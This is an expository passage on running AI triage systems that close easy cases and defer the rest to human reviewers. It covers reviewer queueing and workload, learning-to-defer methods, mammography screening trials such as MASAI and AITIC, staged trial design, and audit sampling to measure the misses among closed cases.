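Increasing the share of time the reviewer is busy from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to their work but makes the wait almost five times as long. Waits are much shorter when ten reviewers share one queue, because a case waits only when all ten are busy. The standard formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of 49 seconds at 80% and 6.6 minutes at 95%, about eight times as long. Both formulas assume that reviewers are on duty whenever cases arrive, but a case that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

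Before it had the model, the organisation needed 417 hours of reviewing time a week to keep its reviewers 80% busy, or 17 people who each spend 25 hours on cases. It now needs 250 hours, or ten people. If it had cut its staff by 70% to match the model's coverage, five people would have 125 hours for 200 hours of work, and the queue would grow by 1,125 cases a week.

Chow's rule misses this problem because it assigns the same penalty to every deferral. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises that assumption, since most organisations have a fixed team that can handle only so many cases an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. One cause is rework, when missed errors come back as new tasks. In design (a), a wrongly closed insurance claim might come back as an investigation that takes far longer than the original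 review.

### When the model meets something new

Suppose a new scanner starts producing 15% of the organisation's cases, and a rule defers all of them because the model wasn't trained on images from that scanner. Reviewers would have received 30% of those 1,500 cases anyway, so the rule adds 1,050 deferred cases a week, for a total of 4,050. Reviewing them takes 270 hours, but the ten reviewers have only 250, so the queue grows by 300 cases every week. The formulas above no longer apply because the queue has no stable average.

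After four weeks, 1,200 cases are waiting. If the developers then fix the problem, the reviewers will have 50 spare hours a week and will need more than a week and a half to clear the backlog.

Reviewers are most useful during such a burst. Without the rule, the model might confidently close many of the new scans. Misses would then rise while the queue stayed short, so a short queue is poor evidence that the model is working well.

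### Let the queue influence what to defer

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study deferral when reviewers can't keep up. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Their system handles each post in three steps:

1. The model keeps or removes the post at once, depending on how harmful posts of its type are on average.
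2. It decides whether to put the post in the review queue as well.
3. It chooses which waiting post reviewers see next. The reviewer sees the post's true harm and reverses the first decision if it was wrong.

A post that nobody reviews has an expected loss of r in each period of its lifetime, ℓ, because the model may have decided wrongly. A post in the queue has that loss only until its review, but it also delays others. Their rule, BACID, sends a post to review if

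β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

In one simulation, every post lasts 500 periods, so β is about 0.032, and there are two types of post. Borderline posts have an r of about 0.35, and usually harmless posts have an r of about 0.08. The model therefore defers a borderline post if at most five posts are waiting, but a usually harmless one only if at most one is.

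A fixed threshold can't adjust in this way. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which one post arrives per period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the model defers everything, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone sees them, while deferring nothing leaves the reviewers idle.

The simulation repeatedly alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID's loss stayed close to that of an ideal schedule, and all five other rules did much worse. One of those five adjusted to the current arrival rates and staffing but did not account for the queue, so planning around the staff rota is apparently not enough.

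Their model also has to learn from the reviews, and a busy queue can prevent that. In one example, text posts are harmful half the time and stay up for a long time, while videos are harmful 95% of the time and stay up for less time. The rule favors reviewing types it has little data on, but texts still fill the queue. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos at all, and the model never learned that videos were harmful. Lykouris and Weng fix this by adding a second queue for posts whose labels would teach the model most. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take from it first.

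The invented organisation could likewise reserve a few reviews a day for cases from the new scanner, even when others look more urgent. It should be more careful about copying the rest of Lykouris and Weng's method, which assumes that reviewers are always right and that the harm of each type of post doesn't change. Their platform also acts on every post immediately, whereas a patient whose scan is in a queue has no result until someone reads it.

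*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to answers from language models, again assuming that experts are always right. The system defers if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the extra waiting it causes for later cases. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a difference only when experts were too slow to finish each review before the next question arrived.

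The invented organisation's cut-off also changes once delays are counted. With its earlier costs, closing a case was cheaper than reviewing it when the risk was below 0.11%. If each deferral also causes delays that cost as much as 3.5 reviews, the cut-off rises to 4.5/900, or 0.5%, which is the threshold the organisation already uses. That threshold looked too high when delays were ignored, but it may be reasonable for a very busy team. An organisation that defends it this way should also compare the cost of the delays with the cost of another reviewer.

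### When a wrong label takes longer to correct

Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, model a radiology department where AI labels each scan as suspected positive or negative. Each label has its own queue, and radiologists still review every scan, so this is not design (a). Cai and Zychlinski assume that radiologists take longer to overturn a wrong label than to confirm a right one, which they call the anchoring effect. Their model works as follows:

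1. The AI's accuracy and the prevalence determine what is in each queue. If 15% of patients have the disease and the AI is right about 90% of both sick and healthy patients, the positive queue receives 22% of scans, and 39% of those are false alarms. The negative queue receives 78%, and 1.9% of those are missed disease.
2. Each queue gets a score that combines how fast radiologists read its scans, how costly it is for its patients to wait, how often they give up waiting, and how much the hospital gains by correcting its errors.
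3. Radiologists take scans from the queue with the higher score first.

At the strongest anchoring effect tested, correcting a wrong label takes 2.2 times as long as reading the same kind of patient with the right label. With 10% of labels wrong, the average reading time rises by about 12%. In the example, this raises the workload of four radiologists from 105% to 118% of what they can finish.

Cai and Zychlinski find that the net benefit can then become negative, and suggest that a hospital might do better without AI triage. Their measure only weakly supports that conclusion. It counts the value of correcting the AI's errors, so a more accurate AI can score worse because it leaves fewer errors to correct. A hospital without AI would also have queues. The paper assumes the slowdown, and also assumes that radiologists catch every error. For deferred cases, the safer conclusion is that showing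 reviewers a prediction may make them slower as well as less accurate.

The model also shows that a short average wait can hide long waits for the patients the AI missed. Suppose scans wait 1 hour in the positive queue and 20 hours in the negative one. If the AI misses one sick patient in ten, sick patients wait 2.9 hours on average, but the missed ones wait 20 hours. The invented organisation would have the same problem if it sorted deferred cases by score, because a positive that scored 0.6% would wait behind nearly everything else. A maximum wait for every case would limit the harm. Cai and Zychlinski cite NHS England's recommended limits for imaging reports of 12 hours for urgent patients and 24 hours for other inpatients.

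### Sharing cases among reviewers with limited time

A deferral rule that always picks the most accurate reviewer would send that person every deferred case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each person gets in each batch, such as a day's work. Its method, DeCCaF, trains one model to predict fraud and another to predict whether each analyst would judge a given case correctly. The second model can be trained on past cases that only one analyst reviewed. A solver then assigns the whole batch so that the expected cost is as low as possible.

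Suppose Ana is right on 95% of cases like case 1 and 90% of cases like case 2, while Ben is right on 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. If the system sends case 1 to Ana, the better reviewer, Ben gets case 2, and the average chance of a correct decision is 77.5%. Swapping the cases raises it to 90%. The system can only find the swap by assigning both cases together.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these alerts among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the scenarios below, a missed fraud costs as much as about 18 wrongful rejections. The figures are costs per 100 alerts, with one missed fraud counted as 1.

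| Who decides | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available analyst for each case in turn | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

It clearly beat the case-by-case method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and the models did worse than guessing at predicting which analysts would be right. The base setting gave the classifier only a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so the results don't show what happens when a model closes 70% of cases.

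Alves and colleagues warn that such a system may give its best analyst the hardest cases, making that person's record look worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that analysts can be compared fairly. Personal queues can also lengthen waits, because one reviewer may be idle while another has a backlog. The delay matters little when an insurer assigns work once a day, but it could matter a lot for urgent scans.

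### What to do when there are too many cases

During the new scanner's burst, the organisation has 270 hours of work and 250 hours of reviewers' time. It has four main options:

| Response | What it takes each week | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 300 more cases waiting | Later decisions |
| Add staff | 20 more hours | Money, and perhaps less accurate reviewers |
| Review faster | 3.7 minutes a case instead of 4 | Perhaps more misses |
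| Raise the threshold | 300 more closed cases | About two more positives closed |

Reviewers will probably speed up without anyone deciding they should, because they can see the backlog. This may do little harm at first. The English mammogram readers sped up without catching fewer cancers, but most of their cases were easy. At the invented organisation, each percentage-point drop in the catch rate means about one more missed positive a week. If hurrying lowers the catch rate by more than two points, closing 300 more cases would have been better. The organisation would need months of seeded cases to detect such a small drop, but it can use labelled cases to estimate how many more positives a higher threshold would miss.

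A cap on reviewers' hours keeps them from hurrying but doesn't shorten the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that a cap keeps reviewers' workload bounded however many cases arrive, but that the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also controls how many cases enter the queue.

An insurer can let the queue grow for a few weeks if it tells customers about the delay. A hospital should bring in experienced staff first. If it still has to raise the threshold, it should close only familiar kinds of case and set an end date. A permanent rise is a separate decision that needs new evidence. For both, dropping the routine closed cases mixed into the queue would save about 19 hours but remove a check on the model just when it is receiving unfamiliar cases.

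It is easier to hire for a burst in advance:

| Reviewers | Normal week (200 hours) | Burst (270 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% busy | 135% |
| 10 | 80% busy | 108% |
| 11 | 73% busy | 98% |
| 12 | 67% busy | 90% |

Twelve reviewers would be a sensible number. That is 29% fewer than the 17 the organisation needed before, even though the model closes 70% of cases. They could easily fit the 21 hours of routine and seeded cases into a normal week, but could only just do so during the burst. If the organisation had to switch the model off, the twelve would have 300 hours to do 333 hours of work and would need help within a few weeks.

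## Run a trial before removing people from the easy cases

Twelve reviewers are enough only if the model misses about seven positives among the 7,000 cases it closes each week and the reviewers do as well as the organisation hopes on the other 3,000. The organisation should test both assumptions before it stops reading the easy cases. The best evidence on how to do this comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested AI on old records, run a randomised trial, and had people read scans that an AI had closed.

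### Recalls, interval cancers and non-inferiority

In screening, a recall is an invitation to come back for more tests after a suspicious mammogram. Most recalls are false alarms. (In machine learning, the same word means the share of positives that a model finds.)

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also count cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Some of these cancers grew after the scan, and others were visible but missed. A rise in interval cancers is therefore a good indication that a new method misses more cancers, but it takes about two years to appear.

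Researchers run a non-inferiority trial to check that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin they fix in advance. Suppose the invented organisation will accept finding up to 5% fewer positives. For one week it runs both methods on the same 10,000 cases. The old method finds 90 positives and the new one finds 88. Of these, 84 are the same, 6 come only from the old method and 4 only from the new one. The cases on which both methods agree tell us nothing about the difference, so its 95% confidence interval is approximately:

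(4 − 6) ± 1.96 × √(4 + 6) = −8.2 to +4.2 positives

As a share of 90, that is 9% fewer to 5% more. A 9% loss is beyond the 5% margin, so the result is inconclusive. If ten weeks give the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 4.4% fewer and almost no difference. The new method would then be non-inferior, even though it is very probably worse than the old one. The 5% margin allows a loss of 4.5 positives a week. Before it sees any results, the organisation should decide whether the savings justify that loss.

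### Replaying old records

The easiest test uses cases that people have already read. Developers run the model on them, treat the cases below the threshold as closed by the model, and keep the original readers' decisions on the rest.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues did this with mammograms from Germany's screening programme in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their system recorded the least suspicious scans as normal, raised an alarm on the most suspicious and left the rest to a radiologist. The table shows the results on 82,851 scans from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

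| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on scans it is sure of, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination did better on both and closed 63.0% of scans as normal. The researchers had set the lower threshold so that the AI would wrongly close about 3% of known cancers. The alarm made up for this by catching cancers that one of the two original readers had overlooked.

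These figures leave out some of the most important cases, the cancers that both original readers missed, because the data included only cancers that screening had found. The study also used a single radiologist as its comparison, although two read every scan in the German programme. Leibig and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident AI decision. For the remaining scans, they used decisions from a time when radiologists read all the scans. Vara, which developed the software and employed some of the researchers, funded the study.

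Combining many such studies doesn't remove these limits. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and grouped them by how the programme used the AI. In the table, 1.00 means no difference from the usual reading, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Recalls | Effect on reading |
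|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: the AI decides how many people read a scan, if any | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 44–70% fewer first reads in most studies |
| Second reader: the AI replaces one of two radiologists | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Half the first reads, but often many more disagreements to settle |
| Marks on the image: radiologists read everything | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No fewer reads |

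Triage looks best in the pooled results because it preserved detection and cut recalls by 11%, but none of the five triage studies was a live test of closing scans without a radiologist reading them. Four were simulations, and the fifth was an early report from MASAI, in which a radiologist read every scan. The literature search ended in January 2024, before results came out from the larger trials described below.

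Triage looks safe partly because of how the simulations were designed. Sossavi and colleagues note that each triage study chose its threshold to preserve the programme's past detection rate, which explains why the results cluster so closely around no change. If an AI only closes scans, a simulation can't add cancers or recalls to those in the records, only remove some. In two simulations of this kind, triage detected 121 of 127 cancers in one and 172 of 173 in the other.

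Recalls fell by 8% to 22% in the four simulations but rose by about 5% in MASAI, which used live readers.

### Randomising women while a radiologist reads every scan

MASAI, the Swedish trial reported by Gommers and colleagues, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that it scored 10. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the more suspicious scans. The number of readings fell by 44% because most scans had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI did not test letting the AI clear scans on its own.

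ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the main counts from two years of follow-up.

| | AI support | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
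| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial showed that the interval cancer rate with AI support was non-inferior, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The 12% reduction that ecancer describes is based on small counts, and the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The fall in aggressive subtypes, from 59 to 43, could also be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared later than that, or never. Finding them early may help some women, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Only follow-up over further screening rounds can show how many women are in each group.

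Gommers herself says that MASAI doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. A hospital can reasonably use the trial as evidence for dropping the second reader. Before dropping the remaining reader as well, the hospital would need to know how many cancers that reader caught among the scans the AI scored low.

The German programme mentioned earlier shows why random assignment is worth the trouble. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a study called PRAIM, in which 119 radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use viewing software with AI. The software tagged some scans as normal, though radiologists still read them. It also had a safety net that acted only after a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious. If the AI rated that scan as highly suspicious,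 the software marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This put more of the likely cancers into the comparison group, so the researchers changed their planned analysis to give most weight to scans that were about equally likely to go through either viewer. Before this correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the comparison group. Afterwards, the AI group had 6.7 cancers and 37.4 recalls, compared with 5.7 and 38.3.

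The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The researchers checked it in several ways, including a placebo analysis that found no effect where none should exist, so the correction may well be right. But the result depends on a statistical model, and a randomised trial would have measured it more directly.

PRAIM also estimates what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would be 15.0% lower, and radiologists would do 56.7% less reading. The researchers call this scenario fictitious. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as they did in the study, and that the only detections lost would be the cancers they found despite the normal tag.

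### Reading the closed cases in parallel

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing design (a). Its paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), covers 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Some had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which uses X-rays from several angles to build a stack of thin image slices.

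The trial was paired, so both methods assessed the same women and the groups couldn't differ in age or risk. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI method, software called Transpara labelled scans with a risk score of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with AI support.

| | Standard reading | AI method |
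|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Scans closed unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI method cut readings by 63.6%. It found 15.2% more cancers (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so it was superior on detection. But it also recalled 14.8% more women (95% interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the trial's margin was 5%, so it did not achieve non-inferiority on recall. Because the whole interval lies above the margin, this is evidence of a real increase, and a larger trial would probably not have changed the result. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) gives the same recall rates but wrongly reports that they achieved non-inferiority.

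The researchers hypothesized that the AI method would reduce work by more than 50% without being inferior on detection or recalls, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* (2023), a copy of the trial's registration. The trial met the targets for work and detection but missed the one for recalls.

### How many cancers were in the closed pile

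With parallel reading, researchers can count the cancers in cases the AI closed. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI method and standard reading together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI method alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the AI had closed 11, and radiologists using AI support had read the other 13 without recalling the women.

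Eleven cancers in 19,917 closed scans is a miss rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800, roughly half the invented organisation's rate of 0.1%. The closed scans contained 4% of all known cancers, while the closed cases in the example contained 7% of positives.

In routine use, nobody would have read those 19,917 scans. The 11 women would have received normal results, and the programme would have learned of their cancers only from symptoms, a later screening or an audit sample.

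If Córdoba had closed the same scans without AI support, keeping the standard readers' decisions on all the others, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198. That 5.6% fall is more than the trial's margin allowed. The overall gain came from radiologists finding more cancers, with AI support, in the scans they still read. An organisation that closes cases without giving its reviewers that support, or whose reviewers gain less from it, can't expect the same result.

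ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with its software against 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, because the AI method's total should include the 13 cancers that AI-supported radiologists missed. The article also states that neither the software's US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use, so a hospital could not simply adopt the Córdoba method.

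ScreenPoint Medical also points out that 91% of the missed cancers had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which fits 10 of the 11 in the closed scans. These cancers were evidently hard to see. A programme with one reader per scan would be expected to find about six of the 11, so it would lose less by closing the scans. But the 91% figure also suggests that both readers missed some cancers in the closed scans, which would make 11 an undercount.

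Closed scans look safer when the people checking them can see the AI's rating. The table compares the cancers that radiologists found among scans the AI rated low-risk or normal. The first row comes from *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study in Córdoba.

| Study | What radiologists saw | Low-risk scans | Cancers found | Per 10,000 |
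|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, 2021–22 | The AI's result | 7,917 | 1 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, AI group | At least one of the two used the AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, comparison group | Neither used the AI viewer | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
| AITIC | Standard readers had no AI | 19,917 | 11 | 5.5 |

One explanation is that a "low-risk" label makes radiologists look less closely, as with the silent alarms described earlier, so they miss the same cancers as the AI and its measured miss rate is too low. Some of the gap has other causes. PRAIM used different software and let its radiologists choose which viewer to use, while the earlier Córdoba study was so small that it might have found one cancer instead of the expected four by chance. Still, an organisation that wants to measure its model's misses should use reviewers who can't see the score.

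The average also hides a difference between the two kinds of scan. Based on the workload reduction for each type, the miss rate was about 2 in 10,800 for digital mammography and 9 in 9,100 for tomosynthesis, about five times as high. With only 11 missed cancers, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger, but it would be unwise to assume that one threshold suits both.

AITIC excluded women with breast implants, so a radiologist should read their scans whatever the score. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes women who had had breast surgery. Radiologists found 0.7 cancers per 1,000 of these women's low-risk scans, close to the 0.6 for other women, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 4.1. The group was too small to show whether closing their scans is safe.

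### Why recalls rose

Radiologists recalled about 220 more women with the AI method than with standard reading. Nearly all of the increase came from digital mammography, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, while recalls in tomosynthesis hardly changed. Women whose scans the AI had closed could not be recalled, so the increase came entirely from the 11,384 scans that radiologists read with AI support. They recalled about 15% of those women.

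There are at least three possible reasons for the overall rise:

- **The AI's marks.** Radiologists may have recalled women because the software highlighted something they would otherwise have dismissed.
- **A richer queue.** About 2.1% of the scans they read contained cancer, compared with 0.8% of all scans, and people flag more cases when positives are more common.
- **The local rules.** Elías-Cabot and colleagues explain that in Córdoba either reader can recall a woman, with no meeting to settle disagreements. One extra suspicion is then enough, whereas a German consensus conference might reject it.

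About 13% of recalled women had cancer under both methods, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the old ones. Readers who had only become more suspicious would normally find fewer cancers per extra recall, so the AI's marks probably helped them choose whom to recall. But about 190 more women without cancer went through further tests.

The trial's results don't explain why recalls rose only in digital mammography. The type of image may contribute, because overlapping tissue in a flat image can look like a lump. A radiologist may therefore find an AI mark harder to dismiss there than on a thin tomosynthesis slice. But the earlier Córdoba study, in which radiologists read every scan with AI support, counts against image type as the only cause. Recalls in that study rose more in tomosynthesis (from 4.9% to 5.7%) than in digital mammography (from 6.2% to 6.6%).

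The AI method found about 28 more cancers than standard reading in digital mammography but only about two more in tomosynthesis. The level result in tomosynthesis is less reassuring than it might seem, because the nine cancers lost by closing scans cancelled most of what AI support gained.

### What a paired trial can't measure

AITIC can't show how much harm closing scans would do, because standard reading caught cancers in the scans the AI had closed. Doctors could act on those cancers at once, so they never became interval cancers. Longer follow-up of the women whose scans the AI closed could still reveal cancers that both methods missed.

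A randomised trial could measure the harm, but it would have to be very large. If all 11 closed cancers had become interval cancers, they would have added 0.35 per 1,000 women, raising the rate in MASAI's ordinary group from 1.76 to 2.11. A trial would need about 250,000 women in each group, nearly five times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The paired trial found the 11 cancers with 31,301 women and without a two-year wait.

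Radiologists in a paired trial may also behave differently from those in a system that closes cases. They know that colleagues are reading the same scans without AI, so a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. At the invented organisation, reviewers would know during the trial that the sentence "Nobody else will check this case" was false. Their catch rate could rise or fall once it became true.

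Paired and randomised trials therefore test different things. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so there was then no randomised evidence on leaving scans unread. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises readers not to use the result, because the studies addressed different questions. An organisation should be equally wary of a vendor's claim that "prospective trials" support closing cases.

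### The order for a new system

A new system should pass through the cheap tests first and should not close a case unread until the later ones are complete:

1. **Replay old cases.** Use at least several months of records, including positives that came to light after reviewers had cleared them. This is enough to reject a poor model and choose a provisional threshold, but not to approve a good one.
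2. **Run the model silently.** Let it score new cases while reviewers work as before and can't see the scores. This shows whether the planned share of cases would close on current data. A threshold chosen on old data may need changing at this point, as in the NHS deployment described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.
3. **Run a paired trial.** One team reads every case without the model. Other reviewers receive only the deferred cases, with the same notices, time limits and workload they will have after launch.
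4. **Close a random part of the stream.** The model closes cases unread in, say, a tenth of the stream, and reviewers read everything in the rest. The organisation compares complaints, repeat claims or interval cancers in the two parts.
5. **Extend closing in stages,** with an audit sample from the first day.

The Córdoba team followed much of this order. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes their simulation on 15,987 past examinations. They then introduced the AI as support while radiologists read everything, before running AITIC. The support stage gives staff experience with the AI, but it can't replace step 2, because its miss rates come from people who have seen the AI's opinion.

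The paired trial is the step that needs the most staff time. At the invented organisation, one team needs 333 hours a week to read all 10,000 cases, and the other needs 200 hours to read the deferred ones. Over four weeks, the trial takes 800 hours more than ordinary reading. The model would close 28,000 cases containing about 28 positives, and a team that catches 90% would find about 25 of them. The organisation could then estimate the miss rate among closed cases at between about 0.06% and 0.13%, or slightly higher after allowing for the positives that the team overlooked. If the positives in the closed cases are harder to spot than average, the correction has to be larger.

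Four weeks would be too short to compare the total positives found, which took ten weeks in the earlier example. It would be long enough to show whether false alarms had risen, because there are far more of them. Before the trial, the organisation should set a margin for both measures and count the trial as failed if either measure misses its margin. It should also decide which kinds of case need separate results, such as each type of scanner, and defer to people any kind with too few positives to judge.

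The two teams must not discuss cases, and nobody should read the same case for both teams. The organisation acts on any positive that either team finds, so detection is no worse than with ordinary reading, though more people in the trial may get a false alarm.

An insurer can move to step 4 soon after a good paired trial, because it bears the loss from missed fraud itself. A hospital first needs ethical approval, a device certified to read scans on its own and a plan for telling patients. It should start with the scans that scored lowest, where it expects the fewest cancers, and leave those just under the threshold until last.

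A trial result, like a certified threshold, applies only to the version tested. AITIC and MASAI both used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model on the same kind of scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Even an improved version can move some positives below the threshold. After an update, the organisation should therefore repeat steps 1 and 2, and also repeat the paired trial if many cases move from deferred to closed.

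## Audit the cases no person sees

During a paired trial, a second team reads every case, so the organisation learns how many positives its model closes. After launch, that team goes back to other work, and the organisation gets correct answers only for deferred cases.

Suppose the invented organisation measures its model from an ordinary week's records. Its reviewers found 84 positives, all in the deferred pile, because nobody checked the cases the model closed. The model therefore seems to have sent every positive to reviewers, when it actually sent 93 of 100. The same calculation would give 100% for any model, even one that closed cases at random.

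Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people get a definitive test only if a first test looks suspicious, so the cases the first test misses stay hidden. Few studies of the Pap smear, which looks for early signs of cervical cancer, avoided this bias, and those that did found a sensitivity of about 51%, much lower than the generally accepted figure.

Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. For example, a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether he would skip trial.

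Selective labels can make a failing system look successful. Suppose the organisation handles insurance claims, and the people behind 30 of the 93 deferred frauds learn to write claims that score below 0.5%. Reviewers now find about 57 frauds a week instead of 84. The weekly report shows fraud down by a third, although the number of frauds closed without review has risen from 7 to 37.

The records help predict what would happen if the organisation closed more cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 deferred cases score between 0.5% and 1%, and reviewers' decisions on them give a fair idea of how many more positives would be closed if the threshold were 1%. For cases already below the threshold, the organisation has only the model's scores. It could add these up to estimate the number of misses, but the estimate would be reliable only if the scores were accurate, which is what needs checking.

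Retraining has the same gap. If developers train a new model only on deferred cases, 3.1% of the training set is positive and the clear negatives are missing. Adding an audit sample, a set of closed cases drawn for a person to check, can fill the gap. If auditors check a random 5% of closed cases, each checked case represents 20 closed cases, so developers should count it 20 times in training. On average, this restores the 1% prevalence of the full stream.

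### How many audits it takes

Suppose a share p of the closed cases is positive, and an auditor checks n of them at random. The chance of finding no positives is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If n audits find no positives, the organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that its closed-case miss rate, p, is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, it needs 1,500 audits that find no positives.

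A 5% audit sample sounds thorough, but 5% of 7,000 is only 350 cases.

| True miss rate | Positives closed each week | Chance that 350 audits find none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 70% |
| 0.2% | 14 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 17% |
| 1% (as bad as closing at random) | 70 | 3% |

A clean week is therefore weak evidence, since a model that misses twice as many positives as the organisation believes would still have a clean week half the time. Finding a single miss is also weak evidence, because although it would suggest 20 positives in that week's closed pile, the audit would find at least one miss in 30% of weeks even if the pile held only the expected seven.

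The organisation will usually need more than 1,500 audits. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, there is only a 22% chance that 1,500 audits will find no misses. If they find one, the organisation needs about 2,400 audits in total to support the same claim, and if they find two, it needs about 3,150. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true miss rate of 0.1% misses less than 0.2%, it should plan about 9,700 audits, which take 28 weeks at 350 a week. It should fix the number in advance. If it stops at 1,500 when the audits are clean and continues when they aren't, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

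Fewer audits are enough to notice a large change. In 13 weeks the organisation audits 4,550 closed cases and expects to find four or five misses. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will investigate in about 4% of quarters when the miss rate is still 0.1%, in 56% when the rate has risen to 0.2%, and in 93% when it has risen to 0.3%.

Auditing 350 closed cases a week takes less than seven hours at about 1.1 minutes each. Auditing 1,000 routine closed cases a week, as suggested earlier, would reach 9,700 audits in ten weeks.

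### When the auditor misses them too

These figures assume that auditors recognize every positive they check. If they catch only a share c, the upper bound on the miss rate after n clean audits becomes 3/(n × c). After 1,500 clean audits, the bound is about 0.22% if auditors catch 90% of the positives they check, and 0.4% if they catch 50%.

The catch rate on closed cases may be far below 90%, because the model has already found nothing suspicious in them. In the Córdoba trial, the two standard readers found 11 cancers in the scans that the AI had closed, but apparently only one of these was caught by both. If the readers were equally good and made independent mistakes, those scans contained about 36 cancers, of which each reader caught about a sixth and both missed about 25. This estimate depends on a single shared cancer, so it could easily be several times too high or too low, but it is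 still a reason to doubt that one careful look finds nearly everything.

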